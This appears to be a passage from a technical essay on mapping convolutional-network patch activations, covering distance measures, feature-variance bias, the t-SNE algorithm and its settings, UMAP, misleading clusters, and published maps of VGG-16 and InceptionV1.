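Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same weakness in regularised linear models, where the training objective can leave the scale of each dimension free, making cosine similarities arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* attributes the problem to the training objective and argues that this freedom disappears if training constrains the vectors to length one. That seems right, but it doesn't help here because ordinary image classifiers have no such constraint. Cosine similarity normalises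 the vectors only after training, which does not correct for a stretched axis.

The argument for ReLU layers also holds with max pooling, since multiplying several values by $\lambda$ also multiplies their maximum by $\lambda$. *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017) notes that ReLU and max pooling both have this scaling property and that sigmoids, an older kind of activation function, do not. Zero padding doesn't affect the argument because $\lambda$ times zero is zero. It therefore holds for all of VGG-16's convolutional layers. The argument would fail with local response normalisation, but Yu and colleagues' AlexNet doesn't use it. In a ResNet, channels joined by shortcuts have to be rescaled together.

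Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that, for a ReLU layer, the only invertible linear changes that can pass through the activation function are reordering the channels and multiplying each by a positive constant. They also tested this on a five-layer network that classified small photographs with about 87% accuracy. They either reordered and rescaled one layer's channels at random or rotated them at random, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. The network recovered much better from reordering and rescaling than from rotation.

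This result favours standardisation over whitening. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) observes that any invertible linear change of a representation preserves its information while altering cosine similarities, and recommends relying on quantities that no such change affects. Whitened distance is one such quantity. But most of these changes cannot arise inside a ReLU layer, so whitening greatly amplifies noise to protect mostly against changes that never occur. Standardisation is enough to handle the changes that Godfrey and colleagues found, which are rescaling and reordering of channels. If a channel's values double, its standard deviation doubles too, so the ratio stays the same, and reordering the channels does not affect distances. Godfrey and colleagues instead divided each channel by its norm over the dataset, which also works.

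In the example, standardising over the three patches puts B and C at the same distance from A, 2.12, whatever factor multiplies the second channel. The distances no longer depend on the scale of the weights, but they now depend on which patches are in the sample.

Training favours some scales over others, so the scales in a released network are probably far from arbitrary. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) points out that two rescaled copies of a network generally follow different paths under gradient flow, an idealised version of training. Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, narrows the choice further. For a given function, the penalty is smallest when the weights into a channel and the weights out of it have the same sum of squares. But the course of training and the sizes of the weights determine these scales, and neither is a reason to think that a long axis matters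 more for whether two patches are alike.

### Why the most variable features dominate

Standardising the channels still leaves a deeper problem, because a feature such as colour or shape usually involves many channels at once. Over randomly chosen pairs of patches, the average squared Euclidean distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

or twice the total variance. A feature that accounts for half of the variance therefore accounts for half of the average squared distance. The network can still rely equally on a feature with a tenth of that variance, because later weights can amplify it.

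*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports an extreme case in language models, where one to five dimensions account for nearly all the variation in cosine similarity in the later layers. In one layer of BERT, after a single dimension was removed, the new similarities explained under 5% of the variance in the original ones. Convolutional layers may depend less on a few channels. Listing the channels with the largest $\sigma_i^2$ and their share of the total is an easy way to check.

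Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether the variance a feature explains matches how much the network uses it. They trained small fully connected networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones to report two independent features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The features had separate outputs and were equally common, and the networks reported both perfectly on held-out data. However, according to a later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%.

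Suppose the total variance is 1, the easy feature accounts for 50% of it, the hard feature accounts for 5%, and the rest is unrelated to either. The average squared distance between two inputs is then 0.9 if they agree on both features, 1.1 if they differ only on the hard one, and 2.9 if they differ only on the easy one. The nearest neighbours used to build a map will therefore nearly always share the easy feature, but they will share the hard one only somewhat more often than chance.

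Experiments support this. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. t-SNE did somewhat better than a plot of the first two components because it emphasises near neighbours. But when they trained networks on more easy features, these formed very clear clusters in the t-SNE plots and the hard feature became difficult to find. Fifty components would have been plenty for a network this simple, but may not be for a layer of VGG-16, which represents far more than two features.

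The network did use the hard feature. Pushing the activations along either feature's direction flipped the network's answer for that feature, and affected the other answer only when the push was extremely large. The hard feature's answer flipped after a smaller push, as expected from its smaller variance.

Two causes seem to explain most of the gap. Networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. Hard features can also be computed in more ways, so their variance is spread over several intermediate patterns. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

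The direction of the bias is hard to predict for image networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in synthetic pictures. At the final pooling layer, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly and ResNets represented shape most strongly, though both learned colour most easily. With three objects per picture and a partly different task, the ResNets also favoured colour and texture over shape. A patch map grouped by colour may therefore come from a layer that also encodes shape and passes it on.

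It is less certain how far this applies to classifiers of natural photographs. Lampinen and colleagues cite separate work on ImageNet-trained ResNets, which found that simpler features also tend to matter more to the network's decisions. Variance may therefore be a fair guide to importance more often in those networks than in these constructed tasks.

Changing the distance helps only a little. Standardising channels wouldn't have made the hard feature dominant, because even the units that encoded it usually varied more with the easy one. Comparisons between networks gave similar results with cosine and Euclidean distance. Whitening would give the hard feature equal weight, but it would do the same for every other dimension, and the 2025 paper points out that all but two dimensions in the simple network are irrelevant to its behaviour. The same paper considers the objection that "bias" is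 the wrong word, since the differences in variance are real and affect how the network responds to disturbance. It replies that the bias lies in what people infer from the analysis. That reply holds for patch maps, because a map can show a layer's distances accurately and still be a poor guide to what the layer computes.

### A default and a check

A sensible default for a ReLU layer is Euclidean distance on standardised channels, without PCA when the vectors have a few hundred entries. Standardisation gives too much weight to filters that rarely respond, so these should be left out. Dropping filters that respond to fewer than 1% of the patches is an arbitrary but workable rule, and the report of the map should say how many channels were dropped. Unlike raw Euclidean or raw cosine distance, this default gives the same neighbours for every rescaled copy of the network.

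The accompanying check is to find each patch's nearest neighbours again under a second distance. Cosine on the raw activations is a good choice, because it changes both the scaling of the channels and the treatment of length. If $N_k(i)$ and $N'_k(i)$ are the sets of $k$ nearest neighbours of patch $i$ under the two distances, and there are $n$ patches, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

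The calculation should use the full activation vectors rather than positions on the finished map. A natural value for $k$ is the perplexity, the t-SNE setting that roughly determines how many neighbours each point is matched to. Two unrelated sets of neighbours would overlap by $k/(n-1)$ on average, or 0.0006 for 30 neighbours among 50,000 patches. An overlap far above chance can therefore still be low. For example, an overlap of 0.3 is 500 times the chance level, but it means that seven in ten neighbours differ between the two distances.

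The overall overlap can hide large differences between parts of the map, so it helps to compute the overlap separately for each group of patches discussed in the text. If a group has a low overlap, two further runs will show the cause. The first uses Euclidean distance on the raw channels, which changes only the scaling. The second uses cosine distance after dividing the channels by their standard deviations, without subtracting the means. This changes only how vector length is treated.

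## Computing the map with t-SNE

Once the analyst has chosen a distance measure, t-SNE places the patches on a flat map so that their positions reflect the distances between them. No flat map can reproduce all of these distances exactly. For example, at most three patches can be equally far from one another in a plane, while a layer with 512 filters has room for 513. t-SNE preserves the small distances as well as it can and puts little weight on the large ones.

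In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) built t-SNE on an older method called stochastic neighbour embedding. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities, both in the representation space and on the page, then moves the points on the page until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

### From distances to neighbour probabilities

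For each patch $i$, t-SNE centres a Gaussian on its activation vector $x_i$ and computes

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

This is the probability of choosing patch $j$ when we choose one neighbour for patch $i$ at random, weighting each patch by the height of the Gaussian there. The width $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance.

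Suppose a patch has only three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 4, and the width is 1. The three exponentials are $e^{-0.5}=0.607$, $e^{-2}=0.135$ and $e^{-8}=0.0003$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.742, gives probabilities of 0.817, 0.182 and 0.0005. The third patch is four times as far away as the first but has less than a thousandth of its probability.

The perplexity measures how many neighbours effectively share the probability:

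$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i)=2^{H(P_i)},\qquad H(P_i)=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

If $k$ neighbours are equally probable and the rest have no chance, the perplexity is exactly $k$. In the example $H$ is 0.69 bits and the perplexity is about 1.6, which is reasonable for one strong neighbour and one weak one. A larger width spreads the probability more evenly:

| Width | Neighbour at 1 | Neighbour at 2 | Neighbour at 4 | Perplexity |
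|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.817 | 0.182 | 0.0005 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 0.673 | 0.313 | 0.015 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.543 | 0.373 | 0.083 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.394 | 0.359 | 0.247 | 2.9 |

The analyst chooses one perplexity for the whole map, and the program searches for the width that produces it at each patch. For a target perplexity of 2, it might try a width of 1, which is too small, then 2, which is too large, then 1.5, which is slightly too large, and soon settle near 1.4. This halving search works because perplexity always rises with width.

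Patches in crowded regions of the representation space get small widths, and patches in sparse regions get large ones. If the three distances in the example were 2, 4 and 8, a width of 2 would give the same probabilities as before. The probabilities therefore no longer show whether a patch's neighbours were close or far in absolute terms.

The probabilities are not yet symmetric. An isolated patch must have neighbours somewhere, but those neighbours have closer patches of their own and give it almost no probability in return. t-SNE averages the two directions:

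$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the number of patches. All the $p_{ij}$ together add up to one, so the average patch has a total of $1/n$. Even the most isolated patch has at least $1/2n$, half the average, because its own probabilities always add up to one. Van der Maaten and Hinton wanted this guarantee because, under a simpler definition with one width for all points, the position of an outlier would hardly affect the result.

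### From probabilities to positions

On the page, where patch $i$ has position $y_i$, t-SNE uses a different curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

The numerator is a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, which is where the "t" in t-SNE comes from. It falls much more slowly than the older method's Gaussian, $e^{-d^2}$. The Gaussian drops to a hundredth of its peak at a distance of about 2.1, while $1/(1+d^2)$ reaches a hundredth of its peak at about 9.9.

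The curve's slow fall compensates for a shortage of space on the map. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1024, so a point can have many others at moderate distances. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only four, so a map that shows small distances accurately has too little room for the moderately distant points and places them too far away. The older method then pulled these points slightly towards one another, and together the pulls crushed the map into its centre. Van der Maaten and Hinton called this the crowding problem. With the Student-t curve, a moderate distance in the representation space matches a much larger one on the map, so the unwanted pulls disappear and gaps can open between groups.

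The program then looks for positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE penalizes separating close neighbours much more than placing unrelated patches together. If two patches are close neighbours with $p_{ij}=0.01$ and the map puts them far apart, so that $q_{ij}=0.0001$, the pair adds 0.046 to the cost function. If the values are swapped, so that the map shows two unrelated patches as close neighbours, the pair's own term is only −0.0005. This second error still raises the cost function indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ sum to one and a larger value for this pair leaves less for true neighbours.

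Substituting the formula for $q_{ij}$ splits the cost into two parts that pull against each other:

$$C=\text{constant}+\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)+\log\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}$$

The sum weighted by $p_{ij}$ is smallest when neighbours sit on top of one another. The last term shrinks as the points move apart, whether or not they are neighbours. Differentiating with respect to the position of patch $i$ gives the gradient:

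$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_j p_{ij}\,\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}-4\sum_j q_{ij}\,\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

The program moves each point a small step against its gradient, again and again. The terms with $p_{ij}$ then act as attraction between neighbours, and those with $q_{ij}$ as repulsion between all points. A pair is in balance when $p_{ij}=q_{ij}$. To smooth the path, each step also includes part of the previous one, called momentum. (Anyone coding this from the 2008 paper should know that its pseudocode prints a plus sign in front of the gradient, which taken literally would increase the cost.)

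Most programs multiply all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant in the first steps, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied them by 4 for the first 50 steps. This makes attraction four times as strong while repulsion stays the same, so groups of neighbours contract into tight clusters with empty space between them. The clusters can then move past one another into a better overall arrangement before the program restores the true values and they expand.

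### Perplexity and the size of the sample

Van der Maaten and Hinton wrote that SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, was fairly robust to changes in perplexity and that typical values were between 5 and 50. They set perplexity to 40 in their t-SNE experiments, which used at most 6,000 points. In a map of 50,000 patches, a perplexity of 30 matches each patch to about 0.06% of the sample. Such a map can show fine distinctions, but it contains very little information about how the groups relate to each other.

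Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, studied these choices on gene activity in individual cells, where samples are often large. They combined two perplexities in one map, the usual 30 and a larger one set by a rule of thumb to 1% of the sample size. On 23,822 mouse brain cells, raising the second perplexity preserved the relations between cell types better but lost some of each cell's nearest neighbours. Nobody appears to have tested the 1% rule on image patches, but the trade-off follows from the algorithm, so it should apply to them too.

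A high perplexity represents rare groups poorly. If only ten patches in the sample show clock faces, each has only nine others like it. At a perplexity of 30, the width has to grow until some twenty unrelated patches also receive substantial probability, and the clock faces are then attracted to those as well. Kobak and Berens found this problem in a sample of retinal cells, where several rare but very distinct types ended up in the middle of the map. An analyst looking for a rare kind of patch should therefore also run a map with a perplexity smaller than the size of the group.

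At a perplexity of 30, most of a patch's effective neighbors can be overlapping patches from the same photograph, which is another reason to take only one position per photograph.

### Starting positions and number of steps

The objective function has many local minima, so the finished map depends on where the points start. Van der Maaten and Hinton started them at random positions close together. Kobak and Berens recommend starting from the first two principal components, suitably scaled. In their experiments, this preserved nearest neighbours as well as a random start did, and the overall arrangement much better. It also makes the result reproducible.

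One objection to starting from the first two principal components is that this may impose structure on the map. Kobak and Berens reply that a random start does so too, since the arrangement of the groups then depends on the random seed. This is persuasive, but for patches the first two components may reflect an uninteresting property such as overall contrast, which would then affect the map's layout.

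The learning rate sets the size of each step. Kobak and Berens report that most programs used a value of 200, which is too low for large samples, and they advise $n/12$ when that is higher than 200. Earlier work had found that 1000 steps were usually enough with this value. A rate that is too low can split a continuous group into several islands that never reunite.

| Setting | Van der Maaten and Hinton | Kobak and Berens | For 50,000 patches |
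|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 40 | 30 combined with $n/100$ | 30 and 500 |
| Starting positions | random | first two principal components | first two principal components |
| Learning rate | 100, then adaptive | $n/12$ if above 200 | about 4170 |
| Early exaggeration | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Steps | 1000 | 1000 | 1000, or more if points still move |

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) demonstrate many of these effects on small artificial datasets. They found that no fixed number of steps suits all data, and advise running the program until the picture stops changing. When they stopped runs after 10 to 120 steps, groups that should have been round appeared as lines or even single points. They also repeated runs from different random starts. At a perplexity of 2, points along a knotted loop appeared as an unbroken circle in two runs and in pieces in the other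 three, while at a perplexity of 50 all five runs looked the same.

### Samples of 100,000 patches or more

The basic algorithm compares every pair of points at every step, which is 1.25 billion pairs for 50,000 patches. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered the algorithm infeasible for samples much larger than 10,000. Their alternative maps only a subset of the points but uses the whole sample to compute the neighbour probabilities. It takes random walks from one mapped point to the next through a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, so two mapped points count as similar when many unmapped points connect them.

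Faster programs keep every point and approximate the forces. The attractive forces take little computation, because $p_{ij}$ is practically zero for all but the nearest neighbours. For the repulsive forces, Barnes–Hut t-SNE treats a distant group of points as a single point. Barnes–Hut t-SNE becomes very slow well above 100,000 points. FIt-SNE is much faster at that size because it interpolates the forces using fast Fourier transforms. Kobak and Berens used it to map a million points with 50 dimensions in 29 minutes on a four-core computer. Finding the nearest neighbours is also slow. *Dimensionality-Reduction Algorithms for Progressive Visual Analytics* (Pezzotti, 2019) argues that approximate computation makes t-SNE far more scalable with a negligible loss of quality.

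In very large maps the groups swell until there is little white space between them, probably because a perplexity of 30 is too small for attraction to balance repulsion. A perplexity of 1% of the number of points would be too slow. Kobak and Berens instead map a random subset of 25,000 points with the settings in the table, place each remaining point next to its nearest neighbours in that map, and start a full run from the result. They multiply all the $p_{ij}$ by 4 throughout the full run, which keeps the groups compact.

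They tried this on about two million cells from mouse embryos. The published t-SNE map of those cells used a random start and a learning rate of 1000. It split some cell types into fragments and mixed up ten developmental trajectories, which the new map separated.

For a map of individual patches, it is usually simpler to use fewer points, since no one can look at a million thumbnails. A sample of 50,000 avoids most of these difficulties.

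### UMAP as an alternative

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is the main alternative to t-SNE. Like t-SNE, it pulls each point toward its nearest neighbours and pushes it away from the rest. According to Kobak and Berens, the two methods use the same attractive forces but different repulsive ones, which UMAP estimates from random samples of points. UMAP's number-of-neighbours setting corresponds to perplexity in t-SNE, and its minimum-distance setting controls how tightly the points pack together.

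Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, used both t-SNE and UMAP on a small convolutional network that distinguished two types of white blood cell. They drew t-SNE maps of its first fully connected layer but chose UMAP to map every layer because it was faster. Each point was a whole image, not a patch. When they replaced the dots with pictures of the cells, they used a high minimum distance so that the pictures overlapped less, which is useful for patch maps too.

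Whether UMAP is faster than t-SNE depends on the t-SNE program. In tests by Kobak and Berens, UMAP took 56 minutes to map 1.3 million cells and FIt-SNE took 14. Both programs may have changed since then.

Kobak and Berens dispute another common reason for preferring UMAP, the belief that it shows the overall arrangement of groups better. The team that published the map of mouse embryos had written that UMAP, unlike t-SNE, put related cell types near one another, but raising t-SNE's learning rate to $n/12$ was enough to achieve the same. Both methods use only nearest neighbours, so neither has much information about large distances. UMAP's pictures most resemble those of t-SNE with all the $p_{ij}$ multiplied by about 4, so UMAP's tidier clusters may reflect stronger attraction rather than sharper divisions in the data.

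*On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), which analyses what UMAP actually minimises, warns that findings from its maps need experimental confirmation. For patch maps, the choice between t-SNE and UMAP probably matters less than the settings. A grouping that appears with only one of the methods needs an explanation.

### Sizes, gaps and outliers

The area a group covers on the map does not show how varied its patches are. The search for widths removes that information, as in the example where doubling all the distances left the probabilities unchanged. When Wattenberg and colleagues mapped two groups of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, the groups came out about the same size. On a patch map, a hundred nearly identical patches of blue sky could cover as much area as a hundred very different patches of fur.

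Another reason gaps between groups are unreliable is that t-SNE effectively ignores differences between large distances. For a patch with a width of 1, two other patches at distances of 10 and 20 have exponentials of about $10^{-22}$ and $10^{-87}$ before division by the sum. Both are effectively zero, even though one patch is twice as far away as the other. Only repulsion acts between such patches on the page, and at large distances, doubling the gap between two points reduces the push between them to about an eighth. How far apart two groups end up therefore depends largely on where they started and on which other groups are in the way.

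Wattenberg and colleagues tested this with three groups of 50 points, where the gap between the second and third groups was five times the gap between the first and second. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well, but at lower values the groups looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each group, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing correctly. So if a patch map shows dogs next to cats and far from cars, this may reflect the layer or be an accident of the layout. Starting from principal components makes such an accident less likely but doesn't rule it out.

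t-SNE also hides outliers. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) measured how extreme an outlier is by the width of the empty band that separates it from all the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). This ratio has no upper limit in the original data. They proved that in a finished t-SNE map it can't exceed about 3.3 once the number of points is large, whatever the data. In practice, it seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom were committing fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters in with everyone else, while a plot of the first two principal components kept most of them separate.

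t-SNE guarantees that every point has at least half the average total probability. An isolated patch must therefore be attracted to something, so it moves in beside the nearest group, however far away that group is in the representation space. A strange patch at the edge of a cluster may be unrelated to the cluster. To find unusual patches, it is better to list those with the largest distance to, say, their tenth nearest neighbour in the representation space.

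### Clusters that are weaker than they look

t-SNE sometimes shows clusters that don't exist in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, which has no groups, and the map at a perplexity of 2 was full of distinct clumps. Even in noise, every point has a nearest neighbour, and at such a low perplexity each point is strongly attracted to just one or two others and repelled by the rest. At a perplexity of 30, the points were spread almost evenly.

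Bergam and colleagues uncovered a subtler problem, which affects every perplexity. Add the same constant $c$ to all the squared distances between points, and each term in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ changes by the same factor:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+c)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_{ik}^2+c)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The probabilities don't change, so the map doesn't either. In the earlier example, the squared distances were 1, 4 and 16. Adding 100 gives 101, 104 and 116, which correspond to distances of 10.05, 10.20 and 10.77. The furthest neighbour was four times as far away as the nearest and is now only 7% further away, but the probabilities are still 0.817, 0.182 and 0.0005.

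To express the consequences for clusters, Bergam and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the silhouette score of the data is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when there is hardly any separation. They proved that for two groups of equal size, one can construct data with any score between 0 and 1, however low, such that all these datasets share one optimal map, and the score of that map is exactly 1. A perfect-looking map therefore doesn't reveal how strong the grouping is in the original space.

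They then built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2638 blood cells. The distances between points in the impostor were all nearly equal, yet its map was practically indistinguishable from the map of the real cells.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. The impostor kept the order of the distances, so every cell had the same neighbours in the same order as before. The groups remained, but were much weaker. This matters for a patch map because a trained network computes the same activations every time it processes a patch, so small differences in activations aren't measurement error. At a sensible perplexity, an isolated island of patches is still evidence that its members tend to be nearest to one another, but not that they are far from the other patches.

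The proof also allows $n$ points to have $n-1$ dimensions, whereas 50,000 patches from a layer of VGG-16 have at most 512. In so few dimensions, one generally can't add exactly the same amount to every squared distance, but noise comes fairly close. If all 512 channels carry independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, every squared distance grows by roughly the same amount, with a variation of only about 6% from pair to pair. Reducing the number of dimensions with principal component analysis also breaks the exact equality, but in experiments on 1000 points Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar maps from data with very different silhouette scores.

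When all the distances are nearly equal, small changes to them can also greatly change the map. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at identical distances from one another and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. t-SNE produced very different maps depending on the changes. UMAP was also unstable on the same data.

A single added point can also hide groups in the data. In one experiment, 400 points in 2000 dimensions formed two clear groups on the t-SNE map, but the groups vanished when one point was added at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, the added point was closer to most points than any of their real neighbours were, so most of the attraction was towards it. UMAP was less sensitive to a single such point, although several could alter its clusters considerably.

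Patches that activate hardly any filters might have a similar effect. If patches have vectors of length $r$ and no active filters in common, they are $1.41r$ from one another but only $r$ from a vector of zeros. A blank piece of wall could then be the nearest neighbour of many unrelated patches. Patches that are closer to other patches than to the blank one would not be affected. Bergam and colleagues did not test convolutional layers, but an easy check is to count how often each patch appears among the nearest neighbours of others, then run the map again without the most frequent ones.

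### The case for using t-SNE anyway

In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that t-SNE recovers groups that are well separated in the original data, even during early exaggeration. The theorem doesn't guarantee that groups on the map exist in the data, which is what a viewer needs to know. It also requires strong separation. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhirong Yang and others that found real datasets with clear groups that don't meet the conditions of such theorems, and that t-SNE doesn't show properly even after some tuning. A patch map without islands is therefore weak evidence that a layer has no groups.

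The insensitivity to added constants may also help to filter out noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. When they mapped two groups in 250 to 4000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions increased, but the map still showed both groups. A method that displayed the distances faithfully would have shown a nearly uniform cloud. Anyone who wants to know whether groups exist may therefore prefer t-SNE. They can then measure how strong the groups are by computing the silhouette score from the activation vectors.

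Van der Maaten and Hinton defended t-SNE with a practical test. They mapped 6000 handwritten digits with the random-walk version, without using the labels, and then classified each digit by its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.13% on the two-dimensional map and 5.75% on the original 784 pixel values. The map had therefore kept nearly everything that distinguishes one digit from another, and the digits were, if anything, slightly easier to tell apart on it than in the original data. Van der Maaten and Hinton conceded that two or three dimensions can never fully represent data that varies in many independent ways, and that minimising the cost function is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

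Many users of these maps seem to pay little attention to such limits. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) reviewed visualization tools for machine learning and found that 16 papers, or 30.8%, used t-SNE or similar projections. Only two of the reviewed papers seemed to acknowledge the risk of misleading structure, and both had decided against projections. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use such projections to confirm hypotheses as well as generate them, in ways that can lead to spurious interpretations. Software protects against only some of these errors. *t-viSNE* (2020), an interactive tool for inspecting t-SNE maps, addresses most of the pitfalls that Wattenberg and colleagues described, but not clusters that arise from random data.

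t-SNE only partly preserves local neighbourhoods, the one kind of structure its most careful defenders claim it preserves. Kobak and Berens mapped 15,500 artificial points from 15 groups in 50 dimensions and checked how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest on the map. With the default settings, the share was only 0.13, though this was about 200 times what chance would give, and the first two principal components scored 0.00. The test was hard because the points within each group were random and had no finer structure to preserve. Two patches that touch on a map probably belong to the same broad neighbourhood of the layer, but checking whether they are among each other's nearest neighbours requires their activation vectors.

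## Drawing the map and reading it, with the published results

t-SNE produces two coordinates for each patch, which still have to be turned into a picture. Putting a small image of each patch at its position works for a few hundred patches. With 50,000, the images in crowded areas cover one another and much of the rest is blank. Every published way of drawing a patch map gets round this by leaving something out.

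### Filling every place with the nearest patch

Yu and colleagues found that their t-SNE layout had many gaps and overlaps, so they filled each place in the picture with the nearest patch. This gives a solid rectangle of images that don't overlap.

Filling the picture also removes most of the information about density. Suppose the picture has 100 × 100 places and the sample has 50,000 patches. At most 10,000 patches can appear, so at least 80% are missing. A tight group of 5000 patches that occupies 1% of the area gets only 100 places. If a patch may fill more than one place, a single patch in an empty corner could fill another 100, and a viewer would take it for a group. Gaps between islands also disappear, because the patches on either side spread until they meet. A plain scatterplot of dots at the same scale, printed next to the filled picture, restores the density and the gaps with little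 extra work.

Yu and colleagues enlarged three regions of the map for each of two VGG-16 layers. At c4_1, one region contained oblique lines and arcs, a second mainly animal fur, and a third mainly the texture of water. At c5_3, the regions contained cars, insects and dog faces.

Next to each region they showed the filters that responded most strongly to its patches, and these add something that the patches alone don't show. In the car region, the filters responded to parts of cars: several to windows, one to the bonnet, others to wheels. In the dog region, each filter responded to whole dogs of a particular appearance or in a particular pose. The layer therefore seems to represent cars by their parts and dogs by their varieties, although both regions look equally orderly on the map. (Because filters differ in scale, dividing each filter's activation by its average over the sample would give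 a fairer ranking.)

The contrast between textures at c4_1 and objects at c5_3 is plausible, but part of it comes from the difference in patch size. Larger patches contain more whole cars, whatever method is used to group them. To separate the effect of patch size from that of the layer's features, one could compute a simple colour and texture description of the same 196-pixel patches and see whether cars still end up together.

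Yu and colleagues concluded that their maps show the network sorting patterns "gradually from low level to high level", but the maps cover only two of the thirteen layers, which is enough to show a difference but not a gradual change. They also didn't say how they chose the six regions or how many patches in each one fitted the description. The regions may be typical, or they may be the six most attractive places on the two maps. The regions are good evidence that such groups exist in these layers, but very little evidence of how much of each layer is organised this way.

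### Averages drawn as pictures

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* replaces the photographs with synthetic images. Carter and colleagues took their million activation vectors from InceptionV1, which won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest. They laid the vectors out in the plane with UMAP and drew a grid over the result. They then averaged the vectors in each cell and used feature visualization to produce an image for the average. In some versions, the size of the image reflects the number of vectors in the cell, so the drawing shows density, which a filled map does not.

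Feature visualization starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step until the network's activations $h$ at one position match a target vector $v$. The usual objective is the dot product $h\cdot v$, which an image can increase simply by activating everything strongly. Carter and colleagues therefore maximised

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}}=(h\cdot v)\,\cos^{n}(h,v)$$

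which also rewards pointing in the right direction. Take a target of (1, 0) and two candidate images with activations (10, 10) and (8, 0). The dot products are 10 and 8, so the ordinary objective prefers the first image, half of whose activation has nothing to do with the target. With $n=1$ the scores are 7.1 and 8, and the second image wins.

They also labelled each cell with the class it most supports. For class $c$, they estimated the contribution of an activation vector $h$ as

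$$h\cdot\nabla_h\,\mathrm{logit}_c$$

where $\mathrm{logit}_c$ is the score of the class before softmax, and then averaged over the cell. These labels are not descriptions of what the patches contain. Cells that show nothing but water carry labels such as "starfish" and "sea lion", because water is evidence for those classes. In early layers the contributions are so small that the top label is fairly arbitrary.

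In the middle layer mixed4c, the atlas has a region of animal heads, which gives way to fur and backs, then to legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then to bare ground, sand and finally water. Other regions show text, people, or round food, with the food arranged mostly by colour. The layer does not clearly separate lakes from oceans.

| Layer | What the atlas shows |
|---|---|
| mixed3b (early) | textures and simple patterns |
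| mixed4a | a vague area of mammals |
| mixed4b | animals and people apart, with some fruit and food between them |
| mixed4c (middle) | eyes, leaves, water and other things that many classes share |
| mixed5b (last before the class scores) | images that correspond closely to the output classes |

This agrees with what Yu and colleagues saw in VGG-16, and it covers more layers and more of each one. Carter and colleagues point out that the same confusion with patch size applies.

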